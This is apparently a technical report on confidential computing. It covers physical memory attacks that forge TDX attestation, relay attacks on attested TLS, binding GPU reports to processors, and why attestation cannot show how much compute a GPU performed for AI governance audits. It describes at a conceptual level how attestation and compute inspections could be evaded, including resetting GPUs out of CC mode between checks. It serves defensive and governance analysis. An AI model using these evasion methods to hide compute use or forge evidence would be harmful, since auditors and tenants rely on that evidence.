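Cryptographic integrity mode blocks this attack because data written with one trust domain's key fails the check under another's. It doesn't stop an attacker from forging a launch measurement, because that involves only one key. The attacker launches a trust domain containing any software they like. TDX stores its launch measurement, MRTD, in a control structure encrypted with that trust domain's own key, so the attacker can replace the measurement with that of a legitimate workload, and both modes accept the change.

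When a tenant then asks for evidence, the TDX module produces a valid report with the false measurement. Unlike TEE.fail, this attack doesn't require a stolen key. It also undermines the run-time registers, because a forged MRTD can hide malicious firmware that records false values in them. An attacker with a real H100 attached to the rogue trust domain would not need to use a GPU report from another machine.

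### The effect on SEV-SNP

The results for AMD are different, though reports that an attack "breaks TDX and SEV-SNP" can obscure this. Chuang and colleagues tested a Zen 5 EPYC processor with ciphertext hiding, which controls what software can read but does not protect the wires to the memory modules. With the interposer, they recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside a confidential VM. OpenSSL's code was constant-time, meaning its timing does not depend on the key, but this does not stop an attacker who can recognise the values it writes to memory.

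Those keys belonged to software in the VM. AMD's security processor signs attestation reports with a different key, the VCEK, so the result did not let the researchers forge AMD reports as they had forged Intel's quotes. The difference may come from where each company keeps its keys. Intel's PCK was in a program that ran from encrypted main memory, whereas AMD signs reports on a separate processor inside the chip.

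This is limited comfort to a tenant. An attacker who recovered the private half of k, the VM's key in the attestation exchange, could pose as the VM, show a genuine AMD report and receive the model key.

De Meulemeester and colleagues say DDRop can interfere with protected VMs on AMD processors, but they claim to forge attestation only for TDX. This doesn't make SEV-SNP's reports safer, because *Mior* forged them with software alone.

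### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD don't dispute the TEE.fail results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges that the attack extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, but says the company still considers such attacks out of scope. Intel's memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against a physical attacker, and no protection against alteration or replay. Intel had already declined to issue a CVE, a public vulnerability identifier, for the DDR4 attacks. It said then that the security company Fortanix had also reported a potential attack using an interposer capable of replay, which Intel considered out of scope too. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, because its SEV-SNP white paper excludes physical attacks.

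AMD's position is consistent with what it published in 2020, Intel's less so. Intel cites a 2021 paper on server SGX, but according to Google's reviewers, its TDX white paper promised protection against reading memory, which TEE.fail does.

Nertney and Mandakolathur write in NVIDIA's white paper that interposers on the processor's DDR memory should not be able to leak data. NVIDIA relies on Intel's or AMD's memory encryption to prevent this, but both companies disclaim that protection. TEE.fail extracted keys using such an interposer, so a confidential GPU on these processors does not meet NVIDIA's stated goal. It is safer for tenants to rely on NVIDIA's separate threat model, which treats all physical attacks as out of scope.

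The more basic objection is that TEEs are meant to separate who runs the chip from who controls the data, as Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. On their conference poster, Chuang and colleagues summarise the consequence of the vendors' position: "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud." Confidential computing still protects a tenant who trusts the operator from other tenants and network intruders, but it offers much less to a tenant who bought it because they don't trust the operator.

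The Ritual essay makes the best case for relying on the operator anyway. A large cloud provider's data centre has armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance. An interposer attack there requires several people to bring in equipment, fit it to a live server and take the results out, and any of them could reveal it. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who thinks removing the host from the list of trusted parties is a bad goal. Glaze sees the purpose of confidential computing as making it too difficult for anyone to compel a provider to hand over customers' data.

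That argument holds for a stranger who wants to attack Google's servers. It is weaker for the attackers De Meulemeester and colleagues list, including technicians with access to the racks, suppliers who handle the hardware before delivery, and authorities who can order a provider to open a machine. It fails when the operator is the adversary. Some blockchain networks admit any server with a valid quote, wherever it is, and an AI developer that has to prove something to an inspector may own the building, employ the guards and have months to work on a single machine.

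### What can change without new chips

Customers can ask for cryptographic integrity mode, which Intel offers on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. Intel recommended it in 2025 as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Since DDRop, it is still worth having for tenants who want to protect a running VM, but a verifier can't rely on it to ensure that the launch measurement is true.

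Verifiers can also accept only processors on a list of machines in known, guarded places. Several blockchain projects adopted such location checks after TEE.fail. These checks don't repair the encryption, and they again require trust in an operator, which attestation was meant to replace.

System designers can limit how much one compromised machine exposes. Secret relied on a single master key, so one compromised node was enough to expose the whole network. The Ritual essay points out that adding operators helps integrity but hurts confidentiality. When ten operators run the same computation, one honest operator can reveal that the others falsified the result, but any operator who holds a shared secret can leak it. A company that serves its model from ten providers takes on this confidentiality risk, because each provider needs the weights.

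The weakness is in the circuit that encrypts memory. Intel told the TEE.fail team that a microcode update can't change that circuit, so affected servers will stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use. A new design could randomise the encryption by storing a new random value with each piece of data. Equal data would then no longer give equal ciphertexts, which would stop TEE.fail's dictionary. DDRop would still work, however, because an old ciphertext stored with its old random value would still decrypt. To stop both attacks, the processor has to keep track of the latest version of each block across a terabyte of memory without slowing the server too much. Chuang and colleagues describe this as a problem that still needs research, and *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a hardware fix was not realistic as of 2026.

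## Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

An attacker can sometimes succeed without forging evidence, because a verifier can receive a genuine, fresh report from a sound machine while the user's connection goes to a different one.

Bryan Parno described this problem for TPMs in 2008 and called it the cuckoo attack. Suppose malware has taken over a user's computer, A. When the user asks A's TPM for a quote, the malware forwards the request to computer B, which the attacker owns and keeps clean. B's TPM signs its own PCR values together with the user's nonce, and the malware passes the quote off as A's. The user checks it and concludes that A is clean.

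The nonce doesn't help, because B's TPM signs the user's fresh nonce just as A's would have. B's certificate is genuine too, so the user would have to know in advance which TPM belongs to A. Someone standing next to A could compare its key with one printed on the case, but a cloud customer can't.

A remote customer can instead ask for evidence about the connection. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) introduced RA-TLS, a widely copied method in which the signed report authenticates the server's public key.

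### Attested TLS

TLS encrypts most web traffic. A TLS 1.3 handshake uses a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which the client sends g^x, the server sends g^y, and both derive their encryption keys from the shared secret g^xy. The server also signs the handshake with another key, and its certificate links that key to the website.

Attested TLS adds evidence to this exchange. Two formal studies of it, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and published in 2026, found two different attacks.

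Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, examined protocols, including Intel's RA-TLS, that send the evidence in place of the usual certificate. The client learns which software the server is running but not whose server it is. The measurements don't include the hostname either, according to slides from FOSDEM (2026), a free-software conference. An attacker who controls the network can therefore divert the client to another data centre that runs the same software in a genuine TEE, which is dangerous if the attacker can open the server there. Requiring an ordinary certificate as well makes diversion harder, because the attacker then needs the private key for the right hostname.

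Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, started from a protocol without that flaw and looked for relays. They studied intra-handshake attestation, in which the evidence arrives during the handshake. Their tool, ProVerif, searches for attacks on a protocol while treating its cryptography as unbreakable. They tested seven values that a confidential VM could put in its report data to tie the report to a connection:

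| Value in the report data | Used by |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, originally |
| Separate attestation nonce | – |
| Early exporter, computed from the client's first message | – |
| Server's public key | – |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | – |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated specification |
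| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An IETF draft |

None of the seven prevented relay attacks. The analysis assumes that the hardware is sound and that the attacker can intercept and alter network traffic but can't forge evidence. If the report contains only a nonce, control of the traffic is enough, and the attack works much like Parno's. If the report contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key.

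*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) covers keys that an attacker can predict as well as keys that leak. It cites a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return poorly randomised numbers while signalling success. An attestation report would still certify a key made from such numbers.

The company's exchange for its language model puts a nonce n and a public key k in the report, as Contrast does. If the company used intra-handshake attestation, a relay would go like this:

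1. The company sends n and g^x to the server. The operator intercepts them and passes n to the genuine confidential VM.
2. The VM creates a key pair with public half k and obtains a report containing n and k.
3. The operator extracts the private half of k from the VM.
4. The operator picks a secret z, sends the company g^z with the genuine report, and signs the handshake with the stolen key.
5. The company finds the signature, nonce, key and measurements correct. It sends the model key encrypted under g^xz, which the operator can compute.

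All seven values fail because an attacker in the middle can learn them. A value that depended on the shared secret would expose the relay, because the VM never took part in the exchange that produced g^xz.

### How serious the flaw is, and the fixes

The CVE covers less than the research does. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) applies to versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a platform for computing on several parties' data. The flaw is rated 7.5 out of 10, and according to the entry, an attacker must first extract the TLS key through physical access, a side channel or a similar attack. Edgeless Systems published a separate advisory for Contrast in July, rated 7.4. The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system earlier and missed the relay. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reports that its reviewers used no formal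 methods.

In September, Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable. By then, the consortium had archived its project and the draft had been withdrawn. Sardar and colleagues also argue that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing, because its flaw has a higher severity score than Fabricked's 5.9. The scores are a poor basis for that comparison because they don't cover TEE.fail, which is one way to steal the key that a relay needs. TEE.fail has no score because the vendors consider it out of scope.

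*TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI's reply by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, accepts the findings but points out that the software creates a new key for every connection, which gives a thief little time to use a stolen one. Other systems keep their keys longer. *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026) describes a server that creates its key at start-up and hands out a stored report. An attacker who reads that key once, through a bug in the server's software, can impersonate the server from any computer.

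Stealing the key requires at least partly breaking the VM's isolation, but an attack that recovers one small key may be unable to read hundreds of gigabytes of weights directly.

Cocos AI later disclosed a simpler mistake, rated 9.1 for severity. Its verifier could accept SEV-SNP evidence with empty or missing report data, in which case nothing tied the report to the connection.

Sardar and his co-authors recommend attesting after the handshake. Both sides can then compute a value from the connection's final keys, and the VM includes it in the report. In a relay, the operator has one connection to the company and another to the VM, so the two values differ. The proposal was still undergoing formal analysis when Sardar presented *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* as a talk. It also depends on the VM's software to supply the right value, so an attacker who can run code in the VM, not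 just read its memory, could probably request a report with any value.

Another fix is to protect the key better. Kolga and Albers keep it in an e-vTPM, which signs for the rest of the VM's software without revealing the key. Google Cloud offers this as a preview. An intruder can still request signatures while controlling the server, but can't take the key elsewhere. The key probably remains in ordinary memory modules, so this may not stop an interposer.

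*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TLSLatch, which attests the server's g^y for the current connection and holds back the client's data until the check succeeds. In the relay above, the VM would attest g^y, but the company would have received g^z, so the check would fail. TLSLatch requires no changes to applications or TLS libraries. On Hygon processors, it completed one-kilobyte requests in less than half the time an existing tool took when it wrapped one TLS connection inside another.

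*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) recommends attesting each TEE first, giving it a secret, and building the connection from that secret. Van Lare, who works for Anjuna, which sells this approach, says it makes diversion impossible because an impostor could not attest. That claim is too strong, because a diverted client reaches a genuine TEE that runs the same software and can attest. The secret also has to reach the right TEE, so its delivery must itself be securely bound to that TEE.

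Relayed evidence is still valid. It shows that a genuine TEE somewhere loaded the measured software and, if the report contains a fresh nonce, that the TEE was running when the client asked. But the client can't be sure its data is going to that TEE, so it can't rely on the TEE's isolation to protect that data.

### Pairing the processor's report with the GPU's

A server with a GPU adds a second place where evidence can come from the wrong machine. Intel (2026) describes how its Trust Authority service handles the pair through composite attestation:

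1. Client software in the trust domain collects a TDX quote and, separately, a report from each GPU through NVIDIA's driver.
2. It sends everything to Intel Trust Authority, which checks the quote and forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA's remote service.
3. NVIDIA's service returns a signed token with its results.
4. Intel checks the signature, places NVIDIA's results inside its own token and signs that.

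One request can cover up to eight GPUs. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token, though customers can reduce this dependence by having Intel use a local verifier.

Intel's signature shows that the service received both sets of evidence in one request and that both passed, but not that they came from the same server. Using one nonce for both doesn't show this either, because an operator can forward the nonce to a GPU anywhere.

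*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) puts the GPU's report inside the TDX quote's report data. The field has only 64 bytes, so in practice it would need to contain a hash of the report. The quote then shows that software in the trust domain supplied this GPU report, which prevents anyone from swapping the report later. Malicious software in the trust domain could still supply a genuine report from a GPU in another machine.

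The SPDM session ties the driver to one GPU, because only the GPU that holds the session keys can decrypt what the driver sends, but an outsider can't see that session. In principle, the host could forward the whole session to an H100 in another server. The weights would still reach only a genuine GPU in CC mode, but the company wouldn't know where that GPU was.

An outsider therefore has to rely on the measured guest code to check the GPU before using it. Neither report shows directly that the code did this, and CENSUS found that the GPU's "ready" state doesn't appear in the attestation report.

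### A verifier's policy, line by line

Suppose the company rents a trust domain with eight H100s and uses Intel's service. Let g be a hash of all the GPU evidence. Its key-management service could release the model key only if every line of this policy holds:

| Line | Requirement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intel's signature on the token is valid | The operator writes its own token |
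| 2 | The quote's report data equals H(n, k, g) | An old quote, a quote for another connection, or swapped GPU reports |
| 3 | The processor's security status is "UpToDate" | Known flaws in Intel's components |
| 4 | Debugging is off in the trust domain | The host reads its memory |
| 5 | MRTD and the RTMRs match the company's image | Altered firmware, drivers or programs |
| 6 | Every GPU passes NVIDIA's checks and returns the right nonce | Unapproved firmware, or old GPU reports |
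| 7 | Every GPU reports secure boot on, debugging disabled and no warning | An unsafe setting, or a missing value treated as safe |
| 8 | Driver and VBIOS versions meet the company's minimum | Old firmware that NVIDIA still accepts |
| 9 | The token lists eight GPUs with eight different identifiers | One GPU counted several times |
| 10 | The processor's identifier is on the company's list | A server in an unguarded place |

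Intel's service can evaluate some of these lines, but it doesn't have the company's image or the expected values of n and k. CENSUS advises clients to check the measurements and other fields themselves instead of relying on the service's verdict. For line 10, the company needs the processor's identifier, which is in the certificate that comes with the quote.

If the operator attaches a borrowed GPU report to a genuine quote, line 2 fails, because the approved image hashed the reports it collected itself. An operator who has stolen a PCK can forge a quote that satisfies lines 1 to 9. The forgery may still fail line 10, because Intel's certificate ties the stolen key to the processor it came from, which the company may not have listed. If the key came from a listed server, the forgery passes the whole policy.

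### Tying evidence to a place or an owner

The most direct way to apply line 10 is to keep a list of approved chips, identified by the PPID in Intel's certificates and the chip ID in AMD's reports. The company must then also trust whoever compiles the list to have recorded the right chips, and whoever guards those chips to keep attackers out. Participants in the IETF's discussions have asked how a verifier is supposed to obtain the legitimate identifiers.

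*TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for the identifier of each chip it manages. The verifier compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. The certificate covers the chip's identifier rather than its attestation key because attestation keys change with security updates. The organisation can revoke a certificate without waiting for the chip's manufacturer, for example when it sells a server. Checking a certificate added about 5 milliseconds in tests on TDX. The company must trust the organisation's physical security and its suppliers, because the scheme doesn't cover attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines.

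Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work similarly and require the same trust in the owner, but cover only SGX and TDX. AMD's VLEK instead ties a report to a cloud provider registered with AMD. The company has to trust that provider to guard its servers and use the key only on them.

*Proof of Cloud* adds a TPM. The confidential VM's report authenticates a key in the host's virtual TPM, and the cloud provider certifies that it owns the TPM. The verifier checks that the measurements in the report and the TPM quote agree, since an attacker might combine a report from one machine with a quote from another. The company must now also trust the provider's certificates and the TPM, which exposes it to any flaws in the TPM. According to *TEE Anchor*, a rival proposal, a quote takes about 300 milliseconds from a virtual TPM and 550 from a physical one.

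A network address is weaker evidence of a machine's location. The system that nests GPU reports in TDX quotes also requires a VM to send all later attestation requests from the same IP address. This makes it harder to start a copy of an encrypted disk elsewhere. But the verifier has to trust the networks that route the address, and an operator who controls the local network could move the machine and keep the address.

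These methods identify the processor's owner or location, but not the GPU's. The company could record the identifiers of the GPUs installed in each listed server, which would reveal when a GPU report came from a different server. Someone trustworthy would have to compile that record and update it after every repair.

Even an accurate list doesn't protect the company from the provider that runs the listed machines. The essay *Move fast, make shit* points out that the cloud provider still decides which machine runs each job. If the provider has extracted the secrets from one chip, it can send a chosen customer's work to that chip. The customer would see a genuine chip, an approved owner and the right data centre.

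## Why attestation does not say how much a GPU was used

Attestation evidence does not include a measure of how much work the GPUs did, even when nobody has forged or relayed it. An H100 keeps internal counters of its activity, and its firmware helps control access to them. The attestation report includes hashes of that firmware, so a verifier can confirm that it is NVIDIA's own. But the hashes do not depend on the counter readings, and the GPU does not sign those readings.

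### An idle month and a busy one

Suppose an AI laboratory runs a server with eight H100s for the 30 days of April. All eight are assigned to one confidential VM, whose measured image contains an operating system, NVIDIA's driver and a program that waits for jobs. An inspector collects evidence from the server on the first day and again on the last.

In one version of the month, no job arrives and the GPUs sit idle. In the other, the laboratory trains a model the whole time at 40% of the GPUs' peak speed, a realistic rate for a large training run. NVIDIA rates the H100's peak for ordinary 16-bit matrix arithmetic at about 989 trillion operations per second, and 30 days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the training takes

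8 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 8.2 × 10²¹ operations.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. By that rule, the laboratory could have trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 170 billion tokens.

| | Idle month | Training month |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements of the VM's software | Same | Same |
| Measurements of the GPUs' firmware | Same | Same |
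| Attestation on 1 and 30 April | Passes | Passes |
| Operations performed | Almost none | About 8.2 × 10²¹ |

The nonces and signatures differ from one report to the next, but they carry no information about the work.

Verifiers check an attestation report by comparing each hash in it with values that NVIDIA published in advance. They can't check a usage figure this way, because nobody can publish in advance how many operations a particular GPU will have done by a given date. The GPU would have to include that number in its signed report, which has no field for it.

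### Who needs the figure

A customer who pays for eight GPUs for a month may want to check that the provider supplied them. An auditor may want to check a limit on AI training. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and finds that all three have relied on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

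At the rate in the example, reaching 10²⁵ operations in 30 days would take about 1,200 such servers. The auditor therefore needs the total number of operations across nearly 10,000 GPUs, and cannot rely on the laboratory to report it, because the laboratory is under suspicion. The laboratory may also own the data centre.

NVIDIA built CC mode to protect a tenant from the host. The goals that Nertney and Mandakolathur list do not include showing a third party what the tenant did, and some of the protections make that harder. For instance, CC mode stops a server's management controller from reading the GPU's performance counters. This protects tenants from prying administrators, but it also helps a dishonest tenant hide its GPU use from an auditor.

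### Counters that reveal too much

NVIDIA disables performance counters when CC mode is fully on because they can leak secrets. The counters track things like memory traffic and the mix of instructions, from which an observer might work out the size of a model's layers or when the model is answering a prompt.

The developer-tools setting turns the counters back on, but NVIDIA (2025) reports in its August release notes that a GPU started with that setting fails attestation. An inspector who relies on NVIDIA's standard checks therefore cannot get working counters on a GPU that passes. The inspector could write a more lenient policy that accepts the developer setting, but the tenant would then lose the protection that disabling the counters provides.

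CC mode also restricts timers and profilers, the tools that programmers use to see where a program spends its time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Asad and Grunseid, describes the effects on B200s:

| Tool | With CC mode fully on |
|---|---|
| Performance counters | Disabled |
| CUDA event timers, which time work on the GPU | Unreliable, and can return negative times |
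| Nsight Systems, NVIDIA's profiler | Runs, but cannot trace work on the GPU |
| The GPU's global timer and ordinary clocks | Work |
| Tracing the VM's requests to its operating system | Works |

A program in the VM can therefore still measure how long a job took, but it is much harder to determine what the GPU did in that time.

Sources differ on whether these restrictions are all permanent. Asad and Grunseid describe the loss of event timers as intentional, a way to prevent timing side channels. An NVIDIA operations guide (2025) calls the timers inaccurate and advises against using them. But NVIDIA's August release notes list them among features that "might be enabled in a future release", separate from those that are incompatible with CC mode, so the timers may come back. The white paper does not suggest that the performance counters will, and its reason for disabling them would still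 apply.

### What a utilisation figure measures

Coarser readings are still available in CC mode, where Asad and Grunseid could see a GPU's utilisation percentage and power draw. But the best-known utilisation figure is the share of time in which at least one GPU kernel was running. A kernel that keeps one of an H100's 132 main processing units busy all month would give a reading of 100%. The laboratory's training run would also give a reading of about 100%, even though it reaches only 40% of peak speed. Treating that reading as 100% of peak speed would give 2.05 × 10²² operations for the server, two and a half times the true total.

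A fault can also distort the utilisation figure. Asad and Grunseid found that earlier programs could leave a B200 in a stale state, in which it showed 100% utilisation and drew more power while doing less work. Someone relying on utilisation and power would have concluded that the GPU was working harder than usual. Restarting the machine fixed the problem, but a restart is harder to do in the middle of a month-long training run than in a benchmark.

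Better figures are available outside CC mode, though they must be used with care. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) studies an interface available since the H100. The interface covers the processing units, the tensor cores that do most of the arithmetic in AI, memory, and traffic over PCI Express and NVLink. Software takes samples before and after a piece of work, at least a tenth of a second apart, and the interface calculates averages for the time between them. The underlying counters run continuously, so these averages include short bursts of activity.

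Wassermann and colleagues monitored 52 servers at RWTH Aachen University, each with four H100s, for four weeks. Utilisation of the processing units had a correlation of 0.95 with energy use, compared with 0.79 for the figure from NVIDIA's standard command-line tool. Some readings looked impossible at first because they showed the processing units busy for a larger share of the time than the GPU as a whole. This happened because the interface counts clock cycles, and the GPU's clock speed varies.

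The two measures tested against NVIDIA's profiler were off by an average of 28.35 and 8.74 percentage points. Correcting for clock speed cut the errors to 2.31 and 0.95 points. An honest operator can therefore get good measurements from an H100, but only after processing the data. An auditor would have to trust that processing as well as the readings.

Software also cannot read the raw running totals through the interface, so an auditor who visited on 1 April and 30 April could not subtract the first total from the second, as they could with an electricity meter.

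### Closed firmware and resets

If NVIDIA added a signed operation count to its next firmware release, outsiders could not read the code to check it because most of the firmware is closed. They would not know which operations it counted, how it treated different number formats, or whether some maintenance command reset the count. The format matters because an H100's peak speed doubles with 8-bit numbers, so the laboratory's 40% would then come to 1.6 × 10²² operations. A matching hash would show that NVIDIA had released the firmware, but not that its count was right.

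The count would also have to survive resets, but in CC mode each reset erases whatever the last tenant left behind. Resets are routine. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, if the driver shuts down, the GPU will not open another secure session until a reset has scrubbed it.

The laboratory could shut down the confidential VM on 3 April, switch CC mode off, reset the GPUs and train for 26 days. On 29 April it could switch CC mode back on, reset the GPUs again and launch the original image. The inspector's checks on 1 and 30 April would both pass, although the GPUs would have done about 7.1 × 10²¹ operations in between.

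The processor's evidence might reveal part of this. AMD's report contains an identifier for each virtual machine, so the inspector could tell the second VM from the first. That would show an interruption, but not what the GPUs did during it. The reset counts in the host's TPM may not help, because an operator can reset a GPU without restarting the server.

Those TPM counts show that a signed number can persist across restarts. A GPU could in principle keep a similar count of its operations, but NVIDIA does not offer a signed, cumulative usage log.

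### Processor time the host can withhold

For a customer checking a bill, the problem is that the host decides how much processor time a confidential VM gets. Confidential computing protects secrecy and integrity but not availability. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude from their scope a hypervisor that blocks access to a VM, cuts off its network or cuts power to the GPU. Gu and colleagues likewise assume that whoever controls the host can deny service at will.

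Instead of cutting the VM off completely, the host could run its processor cores only 80% of the time and sell the remaining time to someone else. The GPUs would then often wait for commands or data. If training slowed in proportion, the server would complete 6.6 × 10²¹ operations in the month instead of 8.2 × 10²¹. The customer would still pay for 30 days of eight GPUs, and every attestation report would still pass.

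The customer would probably notice that the job was slow but would struggle to prove why. CC mode and badly configured software can also slow a job down, so low speed alone doesn't show that the host is responsible. Running a standard benchmark occasionally would help, unless the host recognised the benchmark and let it run at full speed.

CC mode does rule out one way of overcharging. NVIDIA's operations guide lists the two main features for sharing a GPU, Multi-Instance GPU and Multi-Process Service, as unsupported in this mode, so a customer whose VM holds an attested GPU in CC mode has good reason to think the provider is not selling part of that GPU to another customer at the same time.

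### The argument from Monfared and colleagues

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that TPMs, Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential computing (CC) verify a workload's provenance and isolation but do not reveal how it uses resources. In CC mode, they say, "firmware-level control and resource accounting are not guaranteed". They add that even the H100 has no sealed log, and that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress its counters.

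Their experiments instead test whether giving a GPU puzzles to solve can reveal how busy it is. On an H100 and an older T4, the answers took longer when a language model was running on the same GPU. They describe no test in CC mode and no attempt to forge a counter. Their statements about accounting come from the introduction and the threat model, not from the results.

Other evidence still supports the statement about CC mode well. NVIDIA's white paper lists no accounting goal and states that CC mode disables the counters. Gu and colleagues examined the H100's attestation report closely, and they describe firmware measurements and version information but no usage data.

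The claim about forged counters is plausible for an ordinary server, where the host runs the driver and any monitoring software. Its administrator can change the number after the software has read it, without altering the counter itself. The claim is less clear in CC mode, because a firewall hides most of the GPU's registers from the host and the driver runs inside the tenant's VM. The tenant is therefore the party best placed to falsify a reading in that mode.

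TEE.fail did not break into a GPU in CC mode, so Monfared and colleagues overstate the attack when they cite it as a practical break of NVIDIA's confidential computing. Their conclusion about accounting would hold even if nobody ever broke CC mode.

### A meter inside the guest

Attestation could still help measure GPU use, because it can show which software a confidential VM loaded, and that software could include a meter. The laboratory and the inspector could agree on an image that requires every job to go through a small metering program, and the inspector could check the image's measurements.

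The meter doesn't need the GPU's counters, because it can count work as programs submit it. Multiplying a matrix with m rows and k columns by one with k rows and n columns takes about 2mkn operations. If a program multiplies 8,192 tokens' worth of data by a weight tensor with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the meter adds

2 × 8,192 × 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ operations.

TDX already has the parts needed to sign the result. Every hour, the meter could extend one of the run-time registers with a hash of its running total. Nobody can undo an extension while the trust domain is running, so the hourly totals would form a log that the laboratory could not change without detection. When the inspector sends a nonce, the meter would put a hash of the nonce and the latest total in the report data. The quote would then show that the approved software had supplied that total.

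The meter would have to be hard to bypass, so jobs could not have administrator rights in the VM or direct access to the driver. Counting submissions would not be enough, because a CUDA graph can combine many kernels into one submission. The laboratory's own kernels are even harder to meter, because the meter may not be able to measure how much arithmetic they do. The inspector might have to allow only a fixed set of kernels, which many researchers would find very restrictive.

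If the meter works and the processor's evidence is sound, the inspector gets a trustworthy total for one session, from the launch of the VM to the latest quote. This would be a real advance on current reports. Its limits come from what lies outside the session:

- **Other sessions:** The laboratory can shut down the metered VM and launch another image that has no meter.
- **Time outside CC mode:** The GPUs can train for 26 days with the protections off, as in the earlier example, while the meter truthfully reports almost no work on the other four.
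- **Other chips:** A meter on one server records nothing about a server that the laboratory never declared.

The inspector could remove much of the uncertainty about what GPUs do between sessions by requiring a single session for the whole month. A GPU that leaves a secure session cannot open another without a reset, so if measured software kept the same session open from 1 to 30 April, that would be good evidence that the GPUs did no unmetered work. Hourly challenges would reveal when a session ended. But servers need repairs and updates, and the inspector would have to decide how to interpret each interruption. Even a meter that worked perfectly would not solve the problem of undeclared chips.

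All of this depends on the processor's evidence, which the TEE.fail and DDRop attacks can falsify. Both attacks require physical access, which a laboratory has if it owns its data centre. It could use either one to report any total it wanted.

A customer checking a bill controls the software in the VM, so it can run its own meter and trust the result without attestation. It needs signed evidence only to convince someone else, such as the provider or a court.

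### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA offers its customers a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, that shows how busy their GPUs are. It combines this usage data with attestation, but the GPU signs only the attestation, so the service does not provide a GPU-signed record of usage.

A program called the agent runs on each server and handles two kinds of data. According to NVIDIA, it collects measurements that the GPU has signed with its own certificates and sends them, daily or on demand, to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service for the usual checks.

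Usage data reaches the service separately from attestation. According to the description NVIDIA (2026) released with the agent's source code, the agent monitors power, temperature, clock speeds, utilisation and memory, among other things. It reads these through ordinary monitoring software, stores them in a database on the server and sends them to the service from there.

NVIDIA's *Usage*, part of the agent's manual, describes how a server joins the service. The administrator supplies a token, which the agent exchanges for a second token that it uses whenever it sends data. The second token shows that the data comes from someone with valid credentials, but not that the GPU produced the numbers. The enrolment steps don't include proof that the agent is unmodified, and since the agent is open source, a dishonest administrator could build a version that always reports idle GPUs. An administrator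 can also stop the agent or remove the server from the service with a single command.

According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, version 1.5 of the service added a PDF report of a user's inventory, signed with an NVIDIA certificate. The signature shows that NVIDIA's service issued the PDF and that nobody has edited it since, but if the agent sent false data, the signed report would be based on false data. The notes also list an earlier bug that gave several GB200 GPUs the same serial number, which would matter to an auditor counting chips.

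NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide limits Fleet Intelligence attestation to Blackwell and newer GPUs on systems that are not in confidential computing (CC) mode. An H100 can send usage data through the service but gets no attestation from it.

An owner has little reason to deceive itself, so these limits are not a defect in a product meant to help owners run their own GPUs. When NVIDIA announced the service in December 2025, it stressed that installation is optional for customers and that its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. A mandatory usage log that outsiders could read would be hard to reconcile with those assurances.

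### Billing records

For now, auditors' most practical source is the cloud provider's own billing and operating records. Ansari rates these as usable today, while counters built into the chip to measure use still need research and development. Providers already record which chips a customer used, for how many hours, and how much power and network capacity the chips consumed.

Such records don't show how many operations the chips performed. The laboratory's server used 5,760 GPU-hours in April whether it was idle or training. But the records do limit how many operations were possible. An H100 at peak speed can do about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations in an hour, so a training run of 10²⁵ operations needs at least 2.8 million GPU-hours, or half that with 8-bit numbers. An auditor with complete records could clear every customer whose GPU-hours were too few for such a run, without looking at anyone's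 code. Ansari describes a similar proposal by Egan and Heim, in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a threshold.

Complete, independent records are hard to get. A customer can split a training run among several providers, each of which sees only its own part. A laboratory with its own data centre has no outside provider, so others must again rely on the laboratory's own records. Billing records also do little to help a customer who suspects the provider of overcharging, because the provider wrote them.

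## Attempts to verify GPU use without trusting its firmware

An auditor who can't rely on the laboratory's records, or on counters controlled by closed firmware, can still observe a GPU from outside. Researchers have timed GPUs as they solve puzzles, measured the current they draw, and designed extra hardware to monitor them.

### Timed challenges

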